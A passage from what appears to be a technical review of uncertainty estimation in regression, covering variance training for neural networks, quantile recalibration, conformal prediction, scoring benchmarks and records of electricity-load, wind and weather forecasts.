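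After both changes, every parameter that affects the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error, so if the two networks start from the same values and see the cases in the same order, their means are identical after every update. With β = 1, β-NLL makes only the first change, so the variance can still influence the shared layers.

Jordahn and colleagues object that layers trained only for the mean may discard information the variance output needs. The running example is an extreme case because the true mean is 0 at every input, so nothing in faithful training encourages the shared layers to distinguish low-noise inputs from high-noise ones. If they lose the distinction, the network can do no better than output a variance of 5 everywhere, as forecaster D does. In experiments on QM9, a data set of small molecules, the faithful method's mean log score for free energy was −1.48, compared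 with −2.74 for a network with one constant variance. *CAAL* compromises by training the mean on squared error and letting the variance loss change the shared layers with a weight of only 0.1.

Predicting a variance can improve the mean rather than harm it. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a scale output to three forecasting networks and tested them on five electricity markets. Point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and average squared error fell by between 2.6 and 16.5 per cent. Two of the networks used β-NLL with β = ½, so their results are not evidence for the ordinary log score. The third, which had the largest gain, used the ordinary log score of a Laplace density. Electricity prices occasionally spike, and giving less weight to volatile periods may have helped the networks fit the rest.

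The design of the network matters too. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) uses the plain log score to predict how much a radio signal weakens on its way to a receiver. Over 60 training runs, networks that shared layers between their mean and variance outputs averaged a validation score of 3.37 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while separate networks for the mean and the variance averaged 3.46 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

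A network often fits rare cases badly at first. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, therefore reverse the weighting and give more weight in the mean's loss to cases with a large predicted standard deviation, especially if their outcome is rare. For the least common ages in a set of face photographs, this reduced the mean absolute error to 10.8 years, from 13.4 when training with squared error. A method that only reweighted rare ages reached 11.5, so the comparison with squared error does not isolate the effect of using the predicted standard deviation. Weights that depend on the outcome also pull the predicted mean towards rare values, so training no longer targets the true density.

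### When the network memorises its training data

A large network can fit every training outcome exactly, including the noise. The error y − μ is then zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so each update lowers the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. The loss has no minimum, because every halving of σ lowers it by log 2, or about 0.69.

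Errors on new cases are not zero, so the test score can be very poor. Networks that Jordahn and colleagues trained with the plain log score had a mean test score of 212 on one of the orbital energies in QM9. Nearly all of that comes from the squared z-scores, which must have averaged more than 400 instead of 1.

Penalising complexity can prevent the collapse. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, use separate networks for the mean and the precision, 1/σ², and minimise

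ρ L̄ + (1 − ρ)[γ R(mean) + (1 − γ) R(precision)],

where L̄ is the average training loss and R measures complexity, for example by the sum of a network's squared weights. The number ρ sets how much fitting the data matters relative to simplicity, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks.

To get results that do not depend on the architecture, they replace the networks with smooth functions and let R be the average squared slope. They prove that this problem has no solution unless both the mean and the precision are penalised. If the mean has no penalty, it can pass through all the outcomes, and a constant precision can then grow without limit because it has no slope to penalise. If the precision has no penalty, it can grow without limit wherever the mean matches the outcomes.

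Experiments with networks on simulated and real data gave similar results. With strong penalties, the mean and variance functions were both almost flat. With weaker penalties that fell mostly on the mean, the mean stayed flat and the network treated the pattern in the data as noise. With little penalty on the mean, the mean followed nearly every training outcome. Good fits lay in a fairly narrow region between these extremes, often with sharp boundaries. Wong-Toi and colleagues recommend searching for that region along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which reduces the search from two settings to one.

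However, they assess the spread by the average squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. This is the improper measure described earlier, which favours standard deviations that are too small. It can reveal a collapsed variance, but choosing the final settings by log score on held-out data would be safer.

### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues question whether the mean should be restricted, because very large networks often keep improving on new cases after they have fitted their training data exactly. They instead leave the mean unrestricted and fit the variance to cases not used to fit the mean. Nix and Weigend had already done this with small networks in the second phase of their training procedure, before a final phase that trained the mean and variance together.

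The newer method has three steps:

1. Train a network for the mean with squared error, then freeze it.
2. For each of several layers, fit a variance to held-out cases by minimising the log score. The variance is a linear function of the layer's values, passed through log(1 + eᵃ) to keep it positive.
3. Average the resulting normal densities.

The comparison methods learned the mean and the variance together on the training data. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training these methods when the mean was most accurate on the held-out cases, then used the same cases to choose one constant to multiply all the variances by. The table gives mean test log scores for some of the targets.

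| Target | Constant variance | Plain log score | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability (QM9) | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Internal energy at 0 K (QM9) | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year of a song | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

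The new method had the best score on nine of the ten molecular properties, sometimes by very little. β-NLL scored clearly better on polarisability and on house prices.

The older methods also did much better than their reputation suggests. For the orbital energy that scored 212, multiplying every variance by one constant improved the score to −2.28, almost as good as the new method's −2.30. The networks had often ranked the cases correctly by spread and had only the overall scale wrong. A more flexible correction generally did not improve the results further.

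Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of poorly fitted means came partly from stopping training when the validation log score was best. At that point the variance may already have started to collapse while the mean is still improving. Early stopping can't explain the sine example, where the fit was still poor after ten million updates. Network size may be a better explanation, since Seitzer and colleagues saw improvement with larger networks.

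The experiments also bear on the objection to faithful training. Variances fitted to the last layer alone were usually worse than those fitted to a middle layer. But on 10 of 13 targets, a small non-linear network on the last layer eliminated this difference if its penalty was well chosen. So the information about the noise was mostly still in the last layer, but a linear function could not extract it.

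Fitting the variance after training is especially useful for models that take too much compute to retrain. UMA, a model of molecular energies, was trained on 100 million molecules. Using 10,000 held-out molecules, the new method improved UMA's mean log score to −1.36, from 0.29 with a constant variance, without changing any predicted energy. For one QM9 target, it beat the older methods with only 200 held-out cases.

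Despite its better log score, the new method's intervals contained too many outcomes. Averaged over 13 targets, its 80 per cent intervals contained 88.6 per cent of outcomes, and those of β-NLL contained 88.5 per cent. Even after the scale correction, the shape of the predictive densities did not match that of the errors.

### Separating errors of the mean from errors of the variance

A network that replaces the sine curve with a flat line and predicts a standard deviation of 0.28 has a mean squared z-score of 1. It would pass that check even if the evaluator sorted the cases by predicted standard deviation. The predicted variance accurately describes the network's own errors, but the standard deviation is 28 times larger than that of the noise. Someone who mistook it for the noise level would wrongly conclude that a better model could not help.

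The log score charges for both kinds of error at once. Let the true density at an input be normal with variance s², let the stated mean be wrong by b, and let v² = s² + b². The expected excess over the best possible log score is then

½ log(1 + b²/s²) + [log(σ/v) + v²/(2σ²) − ½].

The first term is the loss from predicting the wrong mean, which remains even with the best variance for that mean. The bracket is the additional loss from predicting a different variance. The table applies the formula to a quiet input in the running example, where s = 1.

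| Error in the mean | Stated sd | Cost of the mean | Cost of the variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The first two forecasts have nearly the same score but different faults. The third predicts the noise variance exactly but still scores worse than the second, which predicts a larger variance that accounts for its error in the mean. At a noisy input, the same error of 1 in the mean would worsen the score by only 0.05.

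With real data, s and b are unknown, but an evaluator can hold one part of the forecast fixed. In the experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, the constant-variance network and the new method share the same mean, so their scores differ only because of the spread and shape of the densities. The new method gains 0.63 on polarisability and 0.61 on internal energy, so its variances helped about as much on the target where it lost as on one where it won.

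The loss on polarisability came from an inaccurate mean, whose average absolute error was 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL. One failed run is a likely cause, because the standard error over three runs was 0.026 and faithful training, which should give an equivalent mean, had an error of 0.050. On house prices the two methods had almost equally accurate means, with errors of 0.308 and 0.304, so the difference in score must come mostly from the variances or the shape of the densities. Training with the plain log score gave the most accurate mean of these three methods, with an error of 0.291, but the worst log score.

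To compare the means of two networks, the evaluator can discard both sets of variances and fit new ones in the same way on the same held-out cases. Comparing a network with the mean-only copy that Stirn and colleagues propose shows whether learning the variance has made its mean less accurate. Comparing means works best separately for groups of inputs, because noisy cases dominate the overall squared error. In the running example, an error of 1 in the mean doubles the mean squared error at quiet inputs but raises it by only a ninth at noisy ones.

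These comparisons do not show how much of a predicted variance is due to noise. Training several networks and applying the law of total variance partly separates noise from epistemic uncertainty. The variance of the networks' predicted means at an input estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their predicted variances estimates the noise. But if all the networks make the same error on part of the curve, their means agree and the decomposition attributes the whole error to noise.

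Repeated outcomes at the same input are more reliable where they exist, because half the squared difference between two of them has an expected value of s², whatever the model predicts. Without repeats, the evaluator can look for a model that uses the same inputs and makes smaller errors on new cases. For the sine curve, the network trained with squared error is such a model, and it reduces the typical error from 0.28 to 0.01. If the evaluator finds no such model, the remaining error may be noise or a pattern that none of the models has found.

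## Comparisons across many data sets

Correcting a model's densities with held-out outcomes can also improve them without changing the model. Many papers compare these corrections, or the models that need them, by averaging results over dozens of data sets. The true noise in these data sets is almost never known, so the conclusions we can draw from a comparison depend heavily on the measure of success.

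### Quantile recalibration

In 2018, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed the most widely used correction. It estimates G, the cumulative distribution of the model's PIT values on held-out cases, and then replaces each stated distribution F(y) with G(F(y)). For example, if 12 per cent of the held-out PIT values are at or below 0.05, the new distribution puts 12 per cent probability below the old 5 per cent quantile. The new PIT values, G(F(Y)), are uniform because G is the distribution of F(Y).

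Forecaster D always states F(y) = Φ(y/√5). For D, G(F(y)) is the share of all outcomes at or below y, so recalibration turns D into B. D's PIT values become uniform and the mean log score improves from 2.224 to 2.154. But the 90 per cent intervals contain only 80 per cent of noisy outcomes, up from 78, and nearly all quiet ones. Recalibration leaves C unchanged because its PIT values are already uniform.

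A single recalibration map is enough if the model makes the same relative error everywhere. For example, a forecaster who states N(0.5) for quiet inputs and N(1.5) for noisy ones halves every standard deviation, and recalibration turns these densities into A's.

If G is exact, recalibration can't worsen the expected log score. It multiplies the stated density at the outcome by g(F(y)), where g is the density of the PIT values. The mean log score therefore falls by ∫ g(u) log g(u) du, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform, which is never negative.

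The CRPS has no such protection when the noise changes. The earlier model Narrow is correct at noisy inputs but halves the standard deviation at quiet ones:

| Model | 90% coverage, quiet / noisy | Mean log score excess | Mean CRPS excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 59% / 90% | 0.40 | 0.023 |
| Narrow, recalibrated | 81% / 99% | 0.09 | 0.040 |

Too many outcomes in the quiet cases fall in Narrow's tails, so the map widens every density, including those for the noisy cases, which were already right. Overall coverage rises from 75 to 90 per cent, but the CRPS gets worse because the CRPS gives the noisy cases more weight.

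### What a conformal guarantee averages over

Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of prediction intervals even if the underlying model is poor. In the simplest version, the user computes the absolute errors of a trained model's point predictions on, say, 99 held-out cases and takes the 90th smallest error as the half-width of every future interval. If the 99 cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 90 per cent probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the new outcome.

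That probability is an average over new inputs and over possible sets of held-out cases. With one set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. More held-out cases shrink this difference, but the coverage is still an average over inputs. In the running example, as their number grows, the half-width approaches 3.85 for both quiet and noisy inputs, which gives B's intervals.

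Several methods let the width vary. One divides each error by a predicted spread before ranking, then multiplies the chosen value by the predicted spread for the new case. Another, conformalised quantile regression (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019), shifts a model's predicted quantiles by an amount learned from held-out cases. The table shows these methods applied, with many held-out cases, to the forecaster who halves every standard deviation. The last row shows the result of shifting each limit separately.

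| Method | Quiet interval | Noisy interval | Coverage, quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 100% / 80% |
| Errors divided by the stated sd | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% / 90% |
| Shifted quantiles | ±2.36 | ±4.01 | 98% / 82% |

Scaling works perfectly here because the stated standard deviations have the right ratio. With C's standard deviations, whose ratio is 2 instead of 3, scaled intervals would cover 96 per cent of quiet outcomes and 84 per cent of noisy ones. Shifting adds the same amount at every input, so it overcorrects the quiet quantiles and undercorrects the noisy ones. Shifting does little harm if the quantiles were already nearly right. All three methods have the same 90 per cent guarantee.

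A third option, called Mondrian, divides the inputs into blocks and runs the procedure separately in each. It works well if the blocks separate low-noise from high-noise cases, but each block needs enough data. With 15 held-out cases in a block, for instance, the highest coverage a one-sided limit can guarantee is 15/16, or 94 per cent.

In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell and colleagues measured the coverage of the scaled and Mondrian variants on a large benchmark. They averaged the absolute coverage errors so that excesses and shortfalls could not cancel across data sets. Scaled intervals had small errors at every level from 20 to 95 per cent, while Mondrian intervals had much larger ones at high levels, perhaps because their blocks were small. TabICL's coverage was close to the target without any conformal step. On an artificial data set whose outcomes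 formed two separate bands, TabPFN recovered the two peaks, but none of the conformal variants did.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, prove that conformal prediction and quantile recalibration are the same method if the conformal procedure ranks PIT values and the estimate of G divides by n + 1 instead of n. This form of quantile recalibration therefore has a finite-sample guarantee, but only on average over inputs.

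### The 57-data-set study

The same paper reports what was then the largest test of calibration for neural regression. The test used 57 tabular data sets with 135 to 50,000 examples each, the largest having been truncated. Each of five random splits assigned 65 per cent of the examples to training, 10 per cent to validation, 15 per cent to recalibration and 10 per cent to testing.

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared three kinds of network. Two output a mixture of three normal densities, one trained with the log score and the other with the CRPS. The third output 64 quantiles. They calibrated these networks either after training, by quantile recalibration or conformalised quantile regression, or during training, by adding a penalty for non-uniform PIT values. They chose the penalty strength that gave the most uniform PIT values on validation data without raising the CRPS by more than 10 per cent.

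The main measure was the average distance between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and the diagonal. It is 0.036 for D and 0 for B and C. It also depends on the size of the test set. Even a perfect model would average about 0.09 with 13 test cases, as in the smallest data set, and about 0.004 with 5,000.

Many of the uncorrected networks were miscalibrated, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It reports that a test rejected calibration on 11 of the 57 data sets after correction for multiple testing. It also reports p-values of zero for most data sets, which would remain significant after any such correction.

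Corrections after training made the distribution of PIT values significantly flatter than penalties during training did, for every type of network. For the mixture networks, they also gave a higher CRPS than the penalties. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to the 10 per cent limit, which applied only to the penalised networks. For the quantile network, conformalised quantile regression was better than the penalties on both measures. Combining a penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it worsened the CRPS and the log score.

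The method used to estimate G also mattered. The empirical distribution of the PIT values is a step function, which has no density. Joining its steps with straight lines gives a density that jumps up and down, and this significantly worsened the log score. A smooth estimate still improved calibration without worsening the log score much.

The study is good evidence that quantile recalibration and conformal methods make PIT values more uniform on ordinary data, as intended. It did not measure calibration at different noise levels, and its networks predate the models that now perform best in comparisons on tabular data.

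### Recalibrating each density separately

A stronger correction would replace each stated density with the distribution of outcomes that follow it, called R in the split of a mean score. Jung, Kelen and Benczúr (2026), in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration*, estimate this distribution using outcomes from past cases with similar densities, so the method works even when no density occurs twice.

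The similarity of two densities depends on the excess CRPS from forecasting one when the other is true. A kernel regression turns the similarities into a weight for each past outcome. Some weights can be negative, so a final step replaces them all with the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The new forecast is the weighted sample of past outcomes. It has no density, so its log score cannot be computed, and it puts no probability on values outside the range of those outcomes.

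The paper tests the method on 11 data sets, with four types of model and 20 random splits. Recalibration uses data that could have trained the model, so one comparison is with an uncorrected model that is also trained on the recalibration cases. The table shows the CRPS of mean-variance networks relative to the same network without recalibration or the extra training cases.

| Data set (test cases) | Kernel method | Quantile recalibration | More training data |
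|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (31) | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Housing (51) | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Energy (77) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wine (160) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Power (957) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Naval (1,193) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Protein (4,573) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The kernel method made a large difference on some data sets, but it did badly on the two smallest, which had only about 55 and 90 recalibration cases. It improved the CRPS in 26 of the 44 combinations of model and data set, including all 11 with a type of random forest. Adding the recalibration cases to the training data gave a better CRPS than the kernel method in 24 of the 44. Some gains may have little to do with noise levels. Wine ratings, for example, are whole numbers, and a sample of past ratings puts probability only on values that can occur.

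The evidence for the kernel method is stronger on calibration than on the CRPS. A kernel test of auto-calibration generally rejected the original models and the other corrections, except on very small data sets, but it generally did not reject the kernel method. The test may have favoured the kernel method because both measured the similarity of densities in the same way. Quantile recalibration was still the best at flattening PIT values.

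### Stronger conformal guarantees

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, obtain a stronger property without assuming anything about the noise. In their simplest method, the user sorts past cases into bins by their inputs and uses the distribution of outcomes in the new case's bin as the forecast. This forecast would be exactly auto-calibrated if it could include the new outcome. Because that outcome is unknown, the method considers every value it might take and reports a band that contains all the resulting distributions. With n past cases in the bin, the band is 1/(n + 1) wide.

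This is consistent with the proofs that no method can give useful coverage guarantees at every input, because a forecast can be auto-calibrated without using the input. In the running example, a single bin for all inputs would give B, while separate bins for quiet and noisy inputs would give A.

A second method replaces the bins with isotonic distributional regression. It assumes an order among the inputs and fits distributions that shift towards higher outcomes along that order. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than auto-calibration but holds even if the assumed order is wrong. The width of the band now varies with the input and indicates how much relevant data there is. Allen and colleagues prove that the average width is at most 14/n^(1/6). Since a band can't be wider than 1, this bound is uninformative until n exceeds about 7.5 million, but the bands were usually narrow in practice.

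They compared both methods with a standard conformal system that adds past errors, adjusted slightly for the position of each input, to a straight-line prediction. In one simulation, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 at x = 1 and about 10 at x = 9. All three methods had flat PIT histograms, but the standard system was underconfident where the noise was low and overconfident where it was high. The other two methods had a CRPS about 8 per cent lower than the standard system's.

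Two applications to real data gave different results. For daily temperatures at 35 European weather stations, the standard system passed the stricter check of threshold calibration and scored about as well as the others, which suggests that the noise hardly changed with the forecast. For the length of stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, all three methods again had flat PIT histograms, but the standard system failed the stricter check. Isotonic regression improved its CRPS by 10 per cent. Part of that gain may come from the shape of the distributions, which jump at the times of day when patients tend to leave, because the standard system smooths over these jumps.

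The new methods sorted the cases by a single number, such as a point prediction of the length of stay. This captures changing noise only if the noise varies with that number. In the running example, every point prediction is 0, so both methods would produce B unless the user supplied a better variable.

### Fine-tuning with different scores

Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned RealTabPFN-2.5, a version of TabPFN, with different proper scores to see how the choice of score affects training. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, in this case on a new objective.

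The scores included energy scores with various values of the power β (β = 1 gives the CRPS), the density power divergence, and the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS). The density power divergence includes the quadratic score as a special case and approaches the log score as its exponent falls to zero. The CRLS evaluates the predicted distribution at every threshold, like the CRPS, but uses a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one.

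The model trained on a given score was often not the best on that score. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β in the evaluation, while versions trained with larger values did not consistently score best on the β they were trained with. Training budgets and other settings may explain this, but the experiments do not separate these causes. The training score is therefore a setting to choose using validation data, even when the evaluation score is fixed.

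Training on squared error lowered the root mean squared error (RMSE) by about 1 per cent on average. The same models improved less, or got worse, on density power scores. Squared error depends only on the predicted mean, so training on it does not penalise inaccuracy in the rest of the density.

### ScoringBench

Widely used benchmarks for tabular regression, such as TabArena and TALENT, rank models mainly by RMSE or the related R². In the running example, all four forecasters predict the same mean and therefore have the same RMSE of 2.24, so a benchmark based on RMSE would score A and D the same.

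In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) compare models on a range of proper scores across 101 data sets. They use five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, with at most 2,400 training and 600 test cases per fold. They rank the models within each data set and average the ranks. The training limit may favour models that need little data, such as TabPFN, over boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, but the authors also ran the benchmark with other limits.

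In the September 2026 results, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 had the best average ranks on the CRPS, at 8.72 and 8.73. The version of RealTabPFN-2.5 trained on the CRLS was third at 11.08, and the original RealTabPFN-2.5 had an average rank of 18.21. Leading pretrained models were significantly better than boosted-tree baselines.

The differences among the leaders are much less certain. With 51 models and 101 data sets, the benchmark's test requires a difference of about 8 in average rank for significance, so even the gap of 7 between the third-placed model and its original version is not significant. About twenty of the entrants are fine-tuned versions of that model. Because so many entrants are nearly identical, a tiny change in score can move a model many places. The effect sizes the benchmark measured for these versions were negligible.

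Rankings also changed with the score. TabPFN-2.6, for example, changed position between leaderboards, and rankings were more similar under scores from the same family than under scores from different families. Landsgesell and colleagues cite an earlier classification study by Merkle and Steyvers that found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier score and the log score. Ranking within data sets prevents those with large outcomes from dominating the result, but the CRPS still gives more weight to noisy cases within each data set.

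The benchmark also tested conformal corrections. They did not improve TabICLv2's interval score (the width of an interval plus a penalty for outcomes outside it) or its other proper scores. A distribution rebuilt from past errors may lose some of the detail in the model's own quantiles.

### Rankings without the true noise

Benchmarks compare models with each other, not with the true densities. If B and D were the only entrants on data from the running example, B would win with a CRPS of 1.195, and readers could not tell from the results that 1.128 was possible. A good average rank also does not show that a model handles changing noise well. The model may rank well because its means are more accurate or its densities have a better shape, or because it does better on data sets where the noise hardly changes.

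*ScoringBench* reports dispersion, a measure aimed at this question. It is the standard deviation of a model's predicted standard deviations across test cases, and is about 1 for A, 0.64 for C and 0 for B and D. But a forecaster who chose between N(1) and N(3) by coin toss would have the same dispersion as A. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore treat it as a secondary measure and note that high dispersion is desirable only if the difficulty of prediction varies. It is usually unknown whether the difficulty varies.

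The benchmark measures calibration by the overall coverage of 90 and 95 per cent intervals and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the PIT values from uniform, neither of which can expose B or C. Grouping the cases by stated spread would help expose C, but with 600 test cases in five groups, each group's coverage at the 90 per cent level would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so only large errors would be visible in a single fold.

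Some of the 101 data sets are artificial. Where the procedure that generated the outcomes is available, an evaluator could compute the true density at every input and measure how far each model's predicted density is from it. These data sets would be informative here only if their noise changed with the input, and good results on them would not guarantee good results on real data.

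## Records of forecasts in use

A forecaster in use receives cases in time order, whereas benchmark cases can be shuffled. Neighbouring cases share the same weather or economy, and the noise may change from one month to the next. Some of the records below come from live forecasting services, and others from researchers who ran the methods over past data in time order.

### Electricity demand in France

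The French grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment, so it needs forecasts of the national load. Because electric heating is common in France, errors in temperature forecasts cause errors in load forecasts. The size of the load errors can depend on the season, the weather and holidays.

De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting*, start with a model that adds up the effects of the calendar, temperature and cloud cover, and adjusts their weights as new data arrive. Its 24-hour-ahead forecast is a normal density whose variance is a constant plus a term for uncertainty about the weights. A second model keeps the same mean but lets the standard deviation vary with the time of year, holidays, temperature, cloud cover and the first model's output.

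Both forecasts were judged well calibrated after 99 stated percentiles were compared with the share of outcomes below each one. The second model lowered the mean CRPS only from 285 to 281 megawatts, but it cut the quantile score by 14 per cent at the 1 per cent level and by 11 per cent at the 99 per cent level.

De Vilmarest and colleagues explain that the CRPS under-represents extreme quantiles. For a correct normal density with standard deviation σ, the expected quantile score at a given level is proportional to σφ(z), where z is the standard normal quantile at that level. Since φ(z) is 0.399 at the median and 0.027 at the 1 per cent level, the median contributes 15 times as much to the CRPS as the 1 per cent level does. The 1 and 99 per cent levels together account for about 0.2 per cent of the total over 99 levels, so the gains at those two levels alone would lower the CRPS by less than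 0.03 per cent.

The quantile levels that contribute most to the CRPS are those that a change of spread affects least. Both models have the same median, so their scores at that level are identical. The running example has the same pattern. Replacing D's densities with A's improves the CRPS by 7 per cent, but it improves the quantile score at the 1 per cent level by 31 per cent. An operator that holds reserves against unusually high demand would care more about the second figure.

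If both models were well calibrated over the pooled data, the gain probably came from narrowing the densities in quiet hours and widening them in noisy ones. Separate calibration plots for holidays or cold days would test this.

Disagreement between forecasts can also help predict the noise. The same study used three weather forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and made a load forecast from each. The table shows how much the quantile score fell at the two extreme levels, compared with the first model using Météo-France's forecast alone.

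| Method | 1% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three load forecasts | 13% | 9% |
| Average, with a changing standard deviation | 18% | 11% |
| As above, with the disagreement between the three as an input | 21% | 17% |

Here disagreement means the standard deviation of the three predicted loads. Adding the disagreement between the predicted standard deviations gave no further improvement in the tails, perhaps because those standard deviations change little over time.

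### Wind speed at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. Each method produced 5,136 forecasts between May and November 2003. The noise at the site changes with the time of day, the season and the prevailing weather pattern.

The persistence method adds each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed, which gives a distribution of 19 values. The autoregressive method fits a normal density to the last 40 days of data from the site, allowing for the daily cycle. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby weather towers. It fits a separate model to each wind pattern and lets the variance change with current conditions.

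| Method | PIT histogram | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Average width of 50% / 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Flat | 50.9% / 89.2% | 2.63 / 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | Hump-shaped | 55.6% / 90.4% | 2.74 / 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | Flat | 51.2% / 88.4% | 2.20 / 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive method came closest to 90 per cent coverage, but its 50 per cent intervals contained too many outcomes. Forecaster D has the same combination of faults, possibly for a similar reason. The autoregressive variance changes only as the 40-day window moves, so it misses changes from one hour to the next. The correlation between the distances of its PIT values from ½, mentioned earlier, also suggests this. The method still has a better CRPS than persistence, even though persistence has a flat histogram.

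The regime-switching method has the best score but the worst 90 per cent coverage. If the 5,136 cases were independent, its shortfall of 1.6 percentage points would be 3.8 standard errors. But the forecasts look two hours ahead and are made every hour, so they overlap, and even an ideal forecaster's results can be correlated from one hour to the next. This correlation can raise the standard error by at most about 40 per cent. The shortfall is then still at least about 2.7 standard errors, so the method's intervals were probably a little too narrow.

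Comparing the average forecast distribution with the observed distribution revealed another fault. The forecasts gave some probability to a wind speed of exactly zero, but hourly averages below 1 metre per second almost never occurred. Replacing the regime-switching method's densities with normal densities truncated at zero later improved the forecasts slightly but consistently.

Monthly scores make the ranking more convincing. The regime-switching method beat the autoregressive one in all seven months, which would happen with probability 1/128 if each were equally likely to win any month. Scores from different periods are not comparable, because some months were harder to forecast than others. The regime-switching method's CRPS in October was 1.08, worse than the autoregressive method's 1.02 in June.

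### Why average width misleads

At Stateline, persistence has narrower 50 per cent intervals than the autoregressive method on average, but wider 90 per cent intervals, so the ranking by average width depends on the level. The average also doesn't show whether the widths vary between inputs. In the running example, a forecaster who states N(2) for every input has the same average 90 per cent width as A, 6.58, but these intervals contain 99.9 per cent of quiet outcomes and 73 per cent of noisy ones.

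A sharpness diagram shows the distribution of prediction interval widths. For each method and coverage level, Gneiting and colleagues drew a box plot marking the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Persistence had the most variable widths, followed by the regime-switching method and then the autoregressive one.

Variable widths are useful only if they change with the noise level. The persistence method's 90 per cent interval runs from the lowest to the highest of its 19 values. Even if the noise level never changed, the range of 19 independent normal values would vary by about 20 per cent from one set to another. Some of the variation in the persistence widths is therefore likely to be chance. A sharpness diagram can't separate this chance variation from real changes in predictability, because it does not use the outcomes.

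### Comparing an ensemble's spread with its error

Meteorologists often check an ensemble with the spread-skill ratio:

√(average variance among the members) / (root mean squared error of the ensemble mean)

A ratio of ensemble spread to error below 1 suggests overconfidence, and a ratio above 1 suggests underconfidence. The benchmark of 1 is slightly too high because the mean of n members is itself uncertain. If the outcome and the members are independent draws from a distribution with variance s², the ensemble mean has an expected squared error of s²(1 + 1/n). A perfect ensemble therefore has a ratio of √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.95 for nine members and 0.99 for fifty.

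This ratio is the earlier comparison of mean stated variance with mean squared error, apart from the square root, and it has the same weakness. B and D have a ratio of exactly 1 although their spread never changes. C's ratio is 0.90 overall, but 1.27 for quiet cases and 0.85 for noisy ones. A bias in the ensemble mean also lowers the ratio, so a low value does not prove that the spread is too small.

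### Weather models trained on the CRPS

Google DeepMind's FGN, the method behind the company's cyclone model, learns by minimising the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, draw only two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each training case. The unbiased estimate of the CRPS is then

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

The penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two draws from the stated density, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. Stating an extremely wide density does not avoid the penalty, because both draws then often land far from the outcome on the same side.

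The spread in FGN's forecasts has two sources. A random vector of 32 numbers perturbs the network at each step to represent noise, and four separately trained networks represent uncertainty about the model. The training loss weights each combination of variable, altitude and location, but these weights do not change from day to day, so at any one place unsettled days still contribute more to the loss than calm ones.

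Alet and colleagues chose the design of FGN, Google DeepMind's weather model, using data from 2022 and tested it on 2023 with 56-member ensembles. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, the company's earlier model, and its calibration was generally similar or better. They compared the forecasts with ECMWF's estimate of the atmospheric state, not with station measurements.

Since July 2025, ECMWF has run AIFS, an AI ensemble trained on the CRPS, alongside IFS, its physics-based ensemble. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked both ensembles' wind speed forecasts, 1 to 15 days ahead, against measurements at 9,246 stations from 13 September to 30 November 2025. Both ensembles were strongly overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms. Both also had a worse mean CRPS than a simple reference forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. AIFS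 scored about 4 per cent worse than IFS.

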